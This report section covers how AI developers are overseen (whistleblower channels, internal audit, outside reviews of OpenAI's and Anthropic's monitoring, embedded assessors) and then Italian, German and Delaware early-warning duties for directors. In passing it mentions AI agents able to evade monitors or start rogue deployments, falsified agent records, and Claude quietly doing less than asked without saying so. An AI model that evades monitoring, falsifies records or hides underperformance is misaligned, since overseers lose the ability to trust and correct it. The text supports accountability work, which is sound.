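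AIWI points out that the channel is only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Some safety concerns are also excluded, because Anthropic may change its thresholds, and an employee who objects that a threshold is too high or was changed for the wrong reasons is therefore not reporting a breach. Outside red-teamers on the feedback platforms, who might have noticed the missing filters, would probably not have counted as employees.

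Anonymity also offers little protection if, for example, only four people knew about the decision being reported. The employee then has to rely on the promise against retaliation, which is easier to trust when someone outside the chain of command enforces it. It would help if a board member received every report, not only those about one officer.

### What people notice

Monitors search model behavior for patterns that the monitors' designers have thought of. Staff can also notice a missing approval, a quietly dropped test, or a colleague under pressure to sign. A monitor would need access to meetings and private conversations to find these, and few employees would accept that.

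People also catch behavior that no monitor was set up to find, such as a model quietly doing less than it could, which involves no forbidden action to flag. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and did not make this clear. According to thezvi, staff discovered this three days later, when they read the notebook by hand. He thinks the refusal was defensible and the problem was that Claude didn't disclose it.

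Anthropic does not appear to have published the number of reports made through the formal channel, so outsiders have little evidence of how much employees use it or how many cases the board reads each quarter. Like the missing alerts on the feedback platforms, a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. The company could learn more by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they know about the channel, would use it, and have ever kept a concern to themselves.

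OpenAI employees report incidents involving its agents, and the company has compared these reports with its monitor's flags. The two employees who warned executives about missing monitoring reportedly wrote to them directly, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to investigate the warning or tell the board. Under Anthropic's rules, a formal report about missing monitoring would at least have appeared in the next quarterly update if the lack of monitoring had breached the policy.

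The two companies also inform the public differently. OpenAI's September framework for reporting misalignment is built around individual incidents, so it can publish an account within weeks of finding one. Anthropic's periodic reports are slower, but they require the company to review its safeguards even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. The missing biological filters had caused no known incident, so a company that published only incident reports might have had no reason to mention them.

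## How internal monitoring is audited

When Anthropic reviewed its own safeguards for the February 2026 Risk Report, it overlooked the feedback platforms. Auditors check safeguards they have no part in running, even where nobody expects trouble. A developer can employ its own auditors or give outsiders access. Most of what the public knows about audits of AI monitoring comes from outsiders, and the companies largely decide what they see.

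### The case for an internal audit unit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need an internal audit unit, the third line in the three lines model. Schuett's reason is that their boards increasingly take part in high-stakes decisions, such as changes to the safety policy, but depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment, for instance by pointing out that its method is flawed.

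Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. Its members dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and some of them then had to resign. Schuett does not claim that an audit unit would have changed the outcome, and he warns that many details are not public.

Auditors could also question a company's safety tests. The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it soon, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. The company may also never run a test that would have produced a worrying result. An auditor can ask how the company chooses its tests, sit in on the discussion of the results and challenge interpretations that seem too generous.

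The same goes for promises to pause, because a pause harms a developer so much that the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether a company follows its framework in substance or only as a formality.

Finally, he suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer whose boss wants to release a model despite the engineer's concerns can talk to the unit more safely because it is outside the chain of command. Because the unit is internal, sensitive information also stays inside the company. At Anthropic, such a unit could receive reports about the chief executive, for which the company's policy has no special rule.

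### Friction, capture and skill

Schuett accepts that auditors would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a developer's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes were public, and they were embarrassing rather than dangerous. A company can hope to keep a failure during internal testing private, so concern for its share price is a weaker reason to accept delays there.

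Managers may also come to control the internal audit unit. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors, even when the auditors formally answer only to the board. Schuett therefore sees outside auditors as an important complement.

The benefits of auditing also depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor with a background in finance could confirm that a monitoring policy exists and that the right people have signed it, without realising that the monitor cannot read some of the traffic. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

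Schuett found no frontier developer with such a unit in 2024 either, judging by public information, though a company could have set one up since without announcing it. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* still treated the unit as something for developers to introduce. Internal audit is standard at listed companies such as Google and Meta, but their auditors do not necessarily look at AI safety.

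### Scope, staffing, frequency and access

The December 2025 paper examines what such a unit should look like. In defining scope, it distinguishes between the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. The ratings in this table come from the paper, and the sample questions fit the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What the auditor examines | Sample question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost and delay |
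|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous skills measure what the model can really do? | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do filters and monitors run everywhere that people or agents use the model? | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Does the person on duty have the authority to stop a run? | Slowly | Low |

Anthropic's missing filters were a failure in the surrounding systems, and OpenAI's handling of its warnings was largely a failure of governance. Neither company would have needed the most expensive kind of audit to find these problems. The paper may overstate how long the cheaper audits stay valid. It predicts that governance will change infrequently, but Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in the five months after rewriting it, and OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring twice within a year.

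When a company chooses its auditors, it has to trade independence against secrecy. Its own employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they may be less willing to criticise their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to trust it with sensitive material. The paper leans towards having an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need.

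Audits can range from annual to continuous, with special reviews after incidents. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. Auditing everything quarterly would take up a lot of the safety teams' time. The paper recommends different frequencies for different subjects. For example, a company could count daily how many agent sessions its monitors covered, and annually review the authority to stop a run, or review it whenever it changes.

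An auditor's access can range from organisation charts to source code. An auditor who saw only policies would have learned that OpenAI had an incident response plan before July 2026. With incident records and some interviews, the auditor might also have noticed that what responders knew on June 27 had not reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Technical access to logs and code gives the best evidence but carries the greatest security risk. The paper lists ways to reduce that risk, including secure rooms for reading sensitive material and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can retrieve it.

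### Testing a control

Auditors usually begin by asking whether a control, as designed, would work if everyone followed it. Anthropic's biological filters would have failed this test because nobody seems to have been responsible for checking them on the feedback platforms.

The auditor then checks whether the control actually runs, normally by drawing a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 60 exchanges at random and looks for a record that the filters checked each one. If the filters skip 5% of all exchanges, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one that they skipped. But in the invented reconciliation table for Anthropic, the feedback platforms made up only 0.8% of exchanges, so a random sample of 60 would have a 62% chance of missing them altogether. Checking ten exchanges from each platform would have revealed the gap with a smaller sample.

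Auditors plant failures to test whether a monitor catches them. If it catches all of 30 planted failures, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Both limits apply only to failures like the planted ones, and auditors can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

The best planted cases test the staff as well as the software. An auditor could plant one late on a Friday, tell only a few people, and measure how long news of it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. This test would have exposed the problem in the hypothetical Friday evening case.

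Auditors also need their own copy of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages at OpenAI, so an auditor should compare an agent's record with something the agent could not have changed, such as network logs from another system.

### Duties without a named owner

Outsiders can see some weaknesses in design. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI. This analysis appears to be the study in which Carlucci and colleagues modelled a typical developer from published documents.

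The researchers used three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to look for accidents that arise from the way parts interact, even when every part does its own job correctly. In code review, for example, an agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. The human reviewer reads the explanation first and then tends to see the code the way the agent described it. The review is therefore less independent than it looks, even though both the agent and the reviewer have done what they should.

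The published frameworks don't name an owner for pausing a model, keeping the access rules up to date, or assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and reporting on it every quarter. California law already requires the assessment and the reports. An internal auditor could ask for the names and find out in an afternoon whether anybody does these jobs.

The analysis also describes how controls weaken gradually. Exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, and the number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable by itself, and people under pressure to be productive keep making similar ones. An auditor who compared the numbers of exceptions, deleted rules, and code changes from quarter to quarter would see the trend, but a single inspection would miss it.

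The researchers worked from public descriptions, so they could report how the companies claim to operate but not how they actually operate. One of their methods assumes that people in the system are doing their best, which fails if an agent is deliberately getting around its controls. The researchers propose publishing summary indicators and giving the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

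### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitors

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

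According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR wanted to know how much of OpenAI's agents' activity the monitors covered, and whether agents could in principle switch off or get around the monitoring. METR found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring, and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

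That estimate is well below OpenAI's own figure of about 99.9%. Both may be correct, because OpenAI's figure covered its internal coding traffic and an earlier period, while the reviewers counted agent traffic from the stronger models. But someone who read only OpenAI's figure would have thought that one session in a thousand went unmonitored, when among the stronger models it may have been between one in sixteen and one in four. The reviewers' range is wide given that they could read the code, perhaps because OpenAI had no independent count of its agents' work that would have let them narrow it.

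METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not disclose these removals on their own. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed public list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to evade it, possibly including a future model trained on the list. It is harder to justify preventing the reviewers from saying how much OpenAI removed and whether it affected their conclusions. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

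OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. In an ordinary internal audit, the auditor would return after a few months, test the fixes and report any unresolved weaknesses to the board. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which may do some of this.

The findings describe the monitoring through July 21. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review and has since rebuilt it, so coverage may no longer be 75% to 94%. OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards.

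### Checking a written argument

A reviewer can also check whether the evidence in a company's written case supports the conclusion that its models are safe enough. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a review of an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Redwood Research has tried the same kind of review on another written safety analysis, which it mostly agreed with, and offers to do more. It wants AI companies to have some outside accountability for whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

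METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models as very low. Anthropic also gave METR additional unpublished material. METR objected to the small staff survey, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

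METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. The lack of reports is useful evidence when a model has many outside users, who would presumably have noticed, but it would mean very little for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

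METR published two versions of the review. The first, which METR recommends, covers the report as METR originally received it. The second accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have fixed its argument before anyone knew what had been wrong with it.

This kind of review depends on the facts a company supplies. METR did not review the section on biological weapons in February, but even a careful reviewer of that section could not have discovered the missing filters without testing. A test of the filters, however, could not have shown whether a survey of 16 people supports a rating of "very low".

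### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines both approaches. This pilot assessed the agents that its four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and reviewed evidence that the companies had not published. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR might include in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

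METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have kept them going against serious security measures.

The four companies' right to approve evidence could have distorted the public report. METR addresses this by stating that nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers have to trust METR on this, rather than the companies.

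The assessment was four months old by the time of the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI had since trained the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI's agents had learned to use the message board. Even if the assessment's conclusion was right in March, it was little evidence about the agents running in July. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically. Assessing a whole company can cover agents and monitors that a test of a single model would miss, but someone still has to decide how long the conclusion remains valid.

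### Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and uses its models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

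Several evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that did a lot of other business with Anthropic would risk losing that business, as well as the evaluation fee, if it published something damaging. The signatories also stand to gain if the companies exclude firms like Accenture, but that does not make their argument wrong. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and US law has barred them since 2002 from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit.

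One advantage of Accenture is that it has far more staff than any of the nonprofit evaluators. METR and Redwood could each send only one person to examine OpenAI's monitors. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also depends on companies continuing to invite it, as Wijk and colleagues disclosed after their investigation at OpenAI. A company can stop paying an evaluator or stop granting it access, so to remove both kinds of dependence, someone else would have to provide the money and guarantee the access.

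### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. METR will look for misconduct that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

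Goodfire's researchers will instead analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

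The published terms vary, as a comparison of two of the new pilots with the summer review shows.

| Reviewers | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI may redact it, and the reviewers may not disclose the redactions themselves |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, code, training records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
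| Transluce | Approved staff, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about models that exist only inside the company |

The assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, as Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an assessment cannot be independent if the company has the final say on much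 of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article's factual points largely match what the assessors have published.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that an evaluator's employees could take trade secrets to a competitor. This concern is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several rivals, so OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The risk to trade secrets is a better reason for company devices and background checks than for letting the company choose which employees an assessor may meet.

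Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and he considers the assessors good choices. But he insists it falls short of Altman's promise and worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing that promise with a weaker one. OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and does not mention the promise. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, which is better than critics of the programme might expect.

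### Talking to employees and publishing the results

The rules for Apollo's conversations with employees matter most for early warning, because the warnings at OpenAI in May and June came from people who had noticed something. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a complaint about management could hardly use this channel. Von Arx points out that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing, and OpenAI's rule allows this mainly for employees it has approved in advance.

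Apollo may publish what it hears in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken and a casual remark should be checked before it becomes a published finding. But OpenAI could decline to confirm something that is true and embarrassing. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

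OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo would find it hard to tell whether a particular refusal was made for a permitted reason. A count of refused requests, with the stated reason for each, would at least reveal any pattern. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

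Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. If the two organizations disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This gives directors the kind of information Schuett wanted internal auditors to provide, though for six weeks rather than permanently.

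The public will learn less, because Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, and outsiders have no other source of warning about those models. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one of them, the committee can act before the model's release, but it will face no outside pressure to do so.

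## Company-law duties to detect danger early: Italy, Germany and Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to admit their outside reviewers and largely set the terms. Company law gives directors less choice about watching for a different danger, the collapse of the business. Italian and German statutes require directors to organise a company so that they notice this danger early. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, judges developed a similar duty in shareholders' lawsuits. The cases concern unpaid suppliers, contaminated ice cream and unsafe aircraft, but the courts ask familiar questions about who kept records, who told the board and who acted.

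### Italy: arrangements suited to the business

Since March 2019, the second paragraph of Article 2086 of Italy's civil code has required every business run as a company, or in another collective form, to set up organisational, administrative and accounting arrangements suited to its nature and size. These arrangements must also help the business detect a crisis, or the loss of its ability to keep trading, in good time. If it detects either, it must act without delay, using one of the legal procedures for overcoming a crisis.

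Organisational arrangements set out who decides what and who reports to whom. Administrative arrangements are procedures for planning and checking, such as budgets and cash forecasts, and accounting arrangements turn the firm's transactions into reliable figures. The article does not list required measures. A small bakery may manage with a bookkeeper and a monthly look at the bank balance, but a shipbuilder that spends two years building each vessel needs a cost forecast for each contract.

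Rossi, in *Dagli assetti organizzativi alla responsabilità degli organi sociali nel codice della crisi*, traces the duty to a 2003 reform that introduced it for joint-stock companies. *Assetti organizzativi, amministrativi e contabili* (2023) explains that the 2019 wording extended the duty to collective businesses in general, including those that are not companies. Sole traders have a lighter duty to adopt "suitable measures".

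The change came with the Crisis Code, which replaced a bankruptcy law from 1942 and took full effect in July 2022. In a draft circular, the Italian tax agency describes the code as the outcome of a shift in approach that began in 2005 (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026). The code tries to reach firms while there is still something to save, whereas the old law dealt mainly with firms that had already failed. It defines a crisis as a state that makes insolvency likely. For a business, this means that expected cash flows will not cover its obligations over the next twelve months (*Nuovo Codice della Crisi di Impresa*, 2022).

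### The Italian warning signs

Article 3 of the Crisis Code requires the arrangements to reveal financial imbalances, show whether the firm can carry its debts for at least the next twelve months, and detect a set of numerical warning signs. Foroeuropeo's *Doveri del debitore* reproduces the article, and Assolombarda's *Segnali utili e soglie di segnalazione nel codice della crisi e insolvenza* gives the thresholds for debts to public bodies.

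| Debt | When it counts as a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Wages | At least 30 days overdue and more than half the monthly wage bill |
| Suppliers | At least 90 days overdue and more than the supplier debts not yet due |
| Banks | More than 60 days overdue, or over the credit limit for at least 60 days, and at least 5% of all borrowing |
| Social security contributions | More than 90 days late, over 30% of the previous year's contributions and over €15,000 (over €5,000 for firms without employees) |
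| Workplace accident insurance | More than 90 days late and over €5,000 |
| VAT | Overdue, over €5,000 and at least 10% of the previous year's turnover, or over €20,000 in any case |
| Debts with the tax collection agency | More than 90 days overdue and over €100,000 for sole traders, €200,000 for partnerships or €500,000 for other companies |

Suppose a firm has a monthly wage bill of €400,000 and is a month behind on €210,000 of wages. That is a warning sign, because the overdue wages are more than half the monthly bill. Suppose it also owes its suppliers €900,000, of which €350,000 is more than 90 days late, €250,000 is a few weeks late and €300,000 is not yet due. That is another warning sign, because the debt more than 90 days late exceeds the debt not yet due. A program could check for both signs every night.

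These risk indicators have fixed thresholds, which managers cannot change for convenience. But they come late, because a firm that has not paid half its wages for a month almost certainly knows already that something is wrong. The twelve-month cash forecast gives the real early warning, and it depends on judgement about future sales and costs.

In 2024, Italy's legislators tried to deal with the timing through an amendment under which the signs count even before a crisis has emerged (Angeloni and Modaffari, 2024, *Emersione della crisi*). The amendment is part of a 57-article decree that took effect on September 28, 2024, according to Edotto's *Il correttivo al Codice della crisi d'impresa*. Under the new wording, directors should treat the signs as help with forecasting rather than proof that the crisis has arrived. The amendment did not change the day counts and percentages, however, so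 a firm that watches only those will still learn of a crisis late.

The arrangements must also supply the figures for a practical test of whether the firm can recover, which compares the debt it has to restructure with the cash it can free up each year. A company that cannot produce those two figures has probably failed the duty. A firm with €6 million of debt to restructure and €2 million of cash a year would need about three years to repay it.

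When a company's debt to one of the public bodies passes that body's threshold, the public body notifies the company and its supervisors, usually a board of statutory auditors, by certified email. If the supervisors see that the company is in crisis, they must tell the directors in writing and give them no more than 30 days to report what they have done about it. A prompt warning counts in the supervisors' favour if somebody later sues them, which gives them a personal reason to warn the directors early.

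### How Italian judges assess the arrangements

In January 2022 the Cagliari court found a company's arrangements inadequate even though the company was not in financial trouble. Commercialisti Brescia, an accountants' body, lists the organisational defects in its review of Italian judgments. The organisation chart was outdated and incomplete, there were no job descriptions, too much depended on a few people, and there was no system for managing and monitoring risks. The court also found no treasury budget, business plan, cash-flow statement or formal procedure for following up unpaid invoices.

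The court considered the breach more serious in a healthy company than in a failing one, because a healthy company has the money to organise itself properly. This fits the purpose of article 2086. The duty has to apply to healthy companies because a system for detecting trouble must be in place before the trouble starts.

Most of the defects in the Cagliari case concerned missing documents, which a judge can easily verify. Together, the gaps were hard to excuse, because without a treasury budget or a cash-flow statement the directors had no way to look twelve months ahead. An outdated organisation chart, by contrast, may do no harm in a firm of fifteen people who sit in the same room, and a company can also have a perfect chart that nobody follows.

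Under the business judgment rule, a court does not hold directors liable merely because a decision turned out badly. It asks whether they informed themselves properly and made a reasonable choice given what they knew at the time. The Rome court applied this rule to organisational choices in 2020, reasoning that the content of the duty is not fixed in advance and depends on the particular business at the time. A judge may therefore ask whether the arrangements were plainly unreasonable when the directors adopted them, but may not substitute arrangements the judge would have preferred.

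Some Italian scholars object that the law requires adequate arrangements, and that directors have no discretion over whether to fulfil a legal duty. The objection is sound for a company that has set up nothing, and the Rome court would not have protected the directors of such a company either. It is weaker for a company that checked its cash every month but, in hindsight, should have checked every week. If courts punished directors for that, directors would adopt whatever arrangements their lawyers could most easily defend, and the duty would become the fixed list that the legislators avoided.

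Shareholders with a tenth of the capital, or a twentieth in a company that raises money on the capital markets, can report serious irregularities to the court without waiting for losses. The supervisory body can also report them. The court can order an inspection and, in the worst cases, remove the directors and appoint an administrator. Claims for damages usually come later, often from the liquidator of an insolvent company.

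### Germany: developments that threaten the company's existence

Germany's central rule is section 91(2) of the Bundestag's *Aktiengesetz (AktG)* (1965), the Stock Corporation Act. The provision, which dates from 1998, requires the management board to take suitable measures, in particular setting up a monitoring system, to detect early any developments that threaten the company's existence.

The government's explanation of the 1998 law gave three examples of such developments: especially risky transactions, errors in the accounts, and breaches of law that seriously affect the company's assets, finances or earnings. A "development" is a change for the worse, so the board has to track how risks change as well as list them. "Early" means while the company can still do something about it.

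Small risks can also threaten a company in combination. Suppose a company has €100 million of equity and faces three risks of €40 million each. It would survive any one of them, but if a weak economy set off all three, it would lose €120 million. Under the German auditors' revised standard of 2020, a company has to look at risks in combination and compare the total with what it can bear. A risk register that lists each danger separately would not show the combined threat unless somebody added up the risks that are likely to occur together.

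Many serious problems fall below the threshold. A large company can pay a heavy fine, or injure a number of people, without coming near insolvency. Section 91(3), in force since July 2021, therefore requires the management boards of listed companies to have an internal control system and a risk management system that are appropriate and effective, given the scale of the business and its risks. These systems also cover risks that the company would survive.

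Section 1 of StaRUG, a law on restructuring companies, extends the basic duty to all businesses whose owners have limited liability. Managers must watch continuously for developments that could threaten the company's existence, take suitable countermeasures, and report without delay to any body that supervises them. According to CMS's *Resilienz Leitfaden für Geschäftsführer und Unternehmensjuristen* (2021), the duty has applied since January 1, 2021, whatever the size or sector of the business. A three-person company still needs to do far less than a car maker to fulfil it.

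PwC's *Pflicht zur Krisenfrüherkennung für die Geschäftsleitung* treats section 1 of StaRUG mainly as a clarification, because managers already had to detect risks early under their general duty of care. Yet BDU, the German management consultants' association, says many smaller firms seem to ignore it. Managers who didn't know about the older duty may not know about section 1 either. StaRUG also sets no separate penalty for lacking an early-warning system, so they may not notice the obligation until an insolvency administrator asks for the records.

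The smallest German firms often have no supervisory body, but the law provides a substitute. When tax advisers, auditors or lawyers prepare a client's annual accounts, they must warn the client about possible grounds for insolvency if the signs are obvious and the client seems unaware of them. Like the Italian notices from public creditors, this warning does not depend on the company's own system. But these professionals give it when they prepare the accounts, which may be months after the trouble started.

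### Written records and the auditor's examination

A Munich court held that Section 91(2) requires the management board to document its early-warning system, although the text does not mention documentation. In 2007 the court annulled a shareholders' resolution approving the board's conduct because the board had not done this, which the court regarded as a serious breach of duty in itself. Such a resolution has limited legal effect, since it does not release managers from claims for damages, but having it annulled is embarrassing and invites further questions.

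Without a written description of the system, staff may not know which changes to report or to whom, and the supervisory board has nothing to compare their conduct against. The system may work well while the person who runs it is there, but a new manager inherits habits that nobody can explain.

Under the Commercial Code, a listed company's outside auditor assesses, as part of the annual audit, whether management has taken the measures that section 91(2) requires and whether the monitoring system can serve its purpose. The supervisory board receives the findings in a separate part of the audit report, which must state whether the system needs improvement. Shareholders see only the auditor's published opinion, so they may not know that the auditor has criticised the company's early-warning system.

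An examination can also miss a great deal. Wirecard, a German payments company, was listed and had an auditor until it collapsed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Legislators responded partly by adding section 91(3), which made broader systems compulsory. But the auditor's statutory assessment still covers only the early-warning system required by section 91(2), not these broader systems.

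### What protects German managers, and what does not

Section 93 of the German Stock Corporation Act has included a business judgment rule since 2005. A manager commits no breach if, in making a business decision, they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. The rule does not cover the decision whether to have an early-warning system, because the law requires one, but managers have discretion over how to build it. They also bear the burden of proving that they acted with proper care, so they have a personal interest in keeping records.

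The best-known judgment concerns bribery at Siemens. In December 2013, the same Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the company's former finance chief, to pay €15 million in damages for failing to ensure that Siemens had an effective system for preventing bribes. The management board had repeatedly received reports of suspicious payments but had not clearly decided which member was responsible for dealing with them. That his colleagues might have resisted stronger measures did not excuse Neubürger, because he could have gone to the supervisory board. He later settled for €2.5 million.

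The court did not decide whether the duty came from section 91(2) or from the managers' general duty to run the company lawfully. Siemens had enough money to survive the scandal, so a case based only on a threat to its existence would have been harder to make. German managers therefore cannot ignore unlawful conduct because the company can afford the fines.

### Delaware: good faith and bad faith

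Delaware has no statute like article 2086 or section 91. Its oversight duty comes from a 1996 decision on Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. He called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

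The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear signs of serious trouble ("red flags"). In both cases, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The shareholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, but it had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board. The system's failure did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

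Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. A board that receives a safety report every quarter but seldom reads past the first page is careless, but under Delaware law its directors would probably not be liable. If an email showed that they had agreed to stop asking about safety because the answers might delay production, a court could infer that they had knowingly abandoned their duty.

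Delaware companies may shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot shield them for bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. So a director who sincerely tries but does badly usually pays nothing, while one who does not try may owe the company a very large sum.

### Blue Bell: food safety that never reached the board

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria from its contaminated products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It then needed emergency money from an investor, which reduced the existing shareholders' stakes.

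Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors and two executives on the company's behalf. According to his complaint, managers knew that inspectors and laboratories had found problems in the plants for years and that tests had repeatedly been positive for listeria. The board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety regularly, and no fixed dates for discussing it. The minutes contained no record of anyone telling the directors about the positive tests, though managers had passed on some favourable information.

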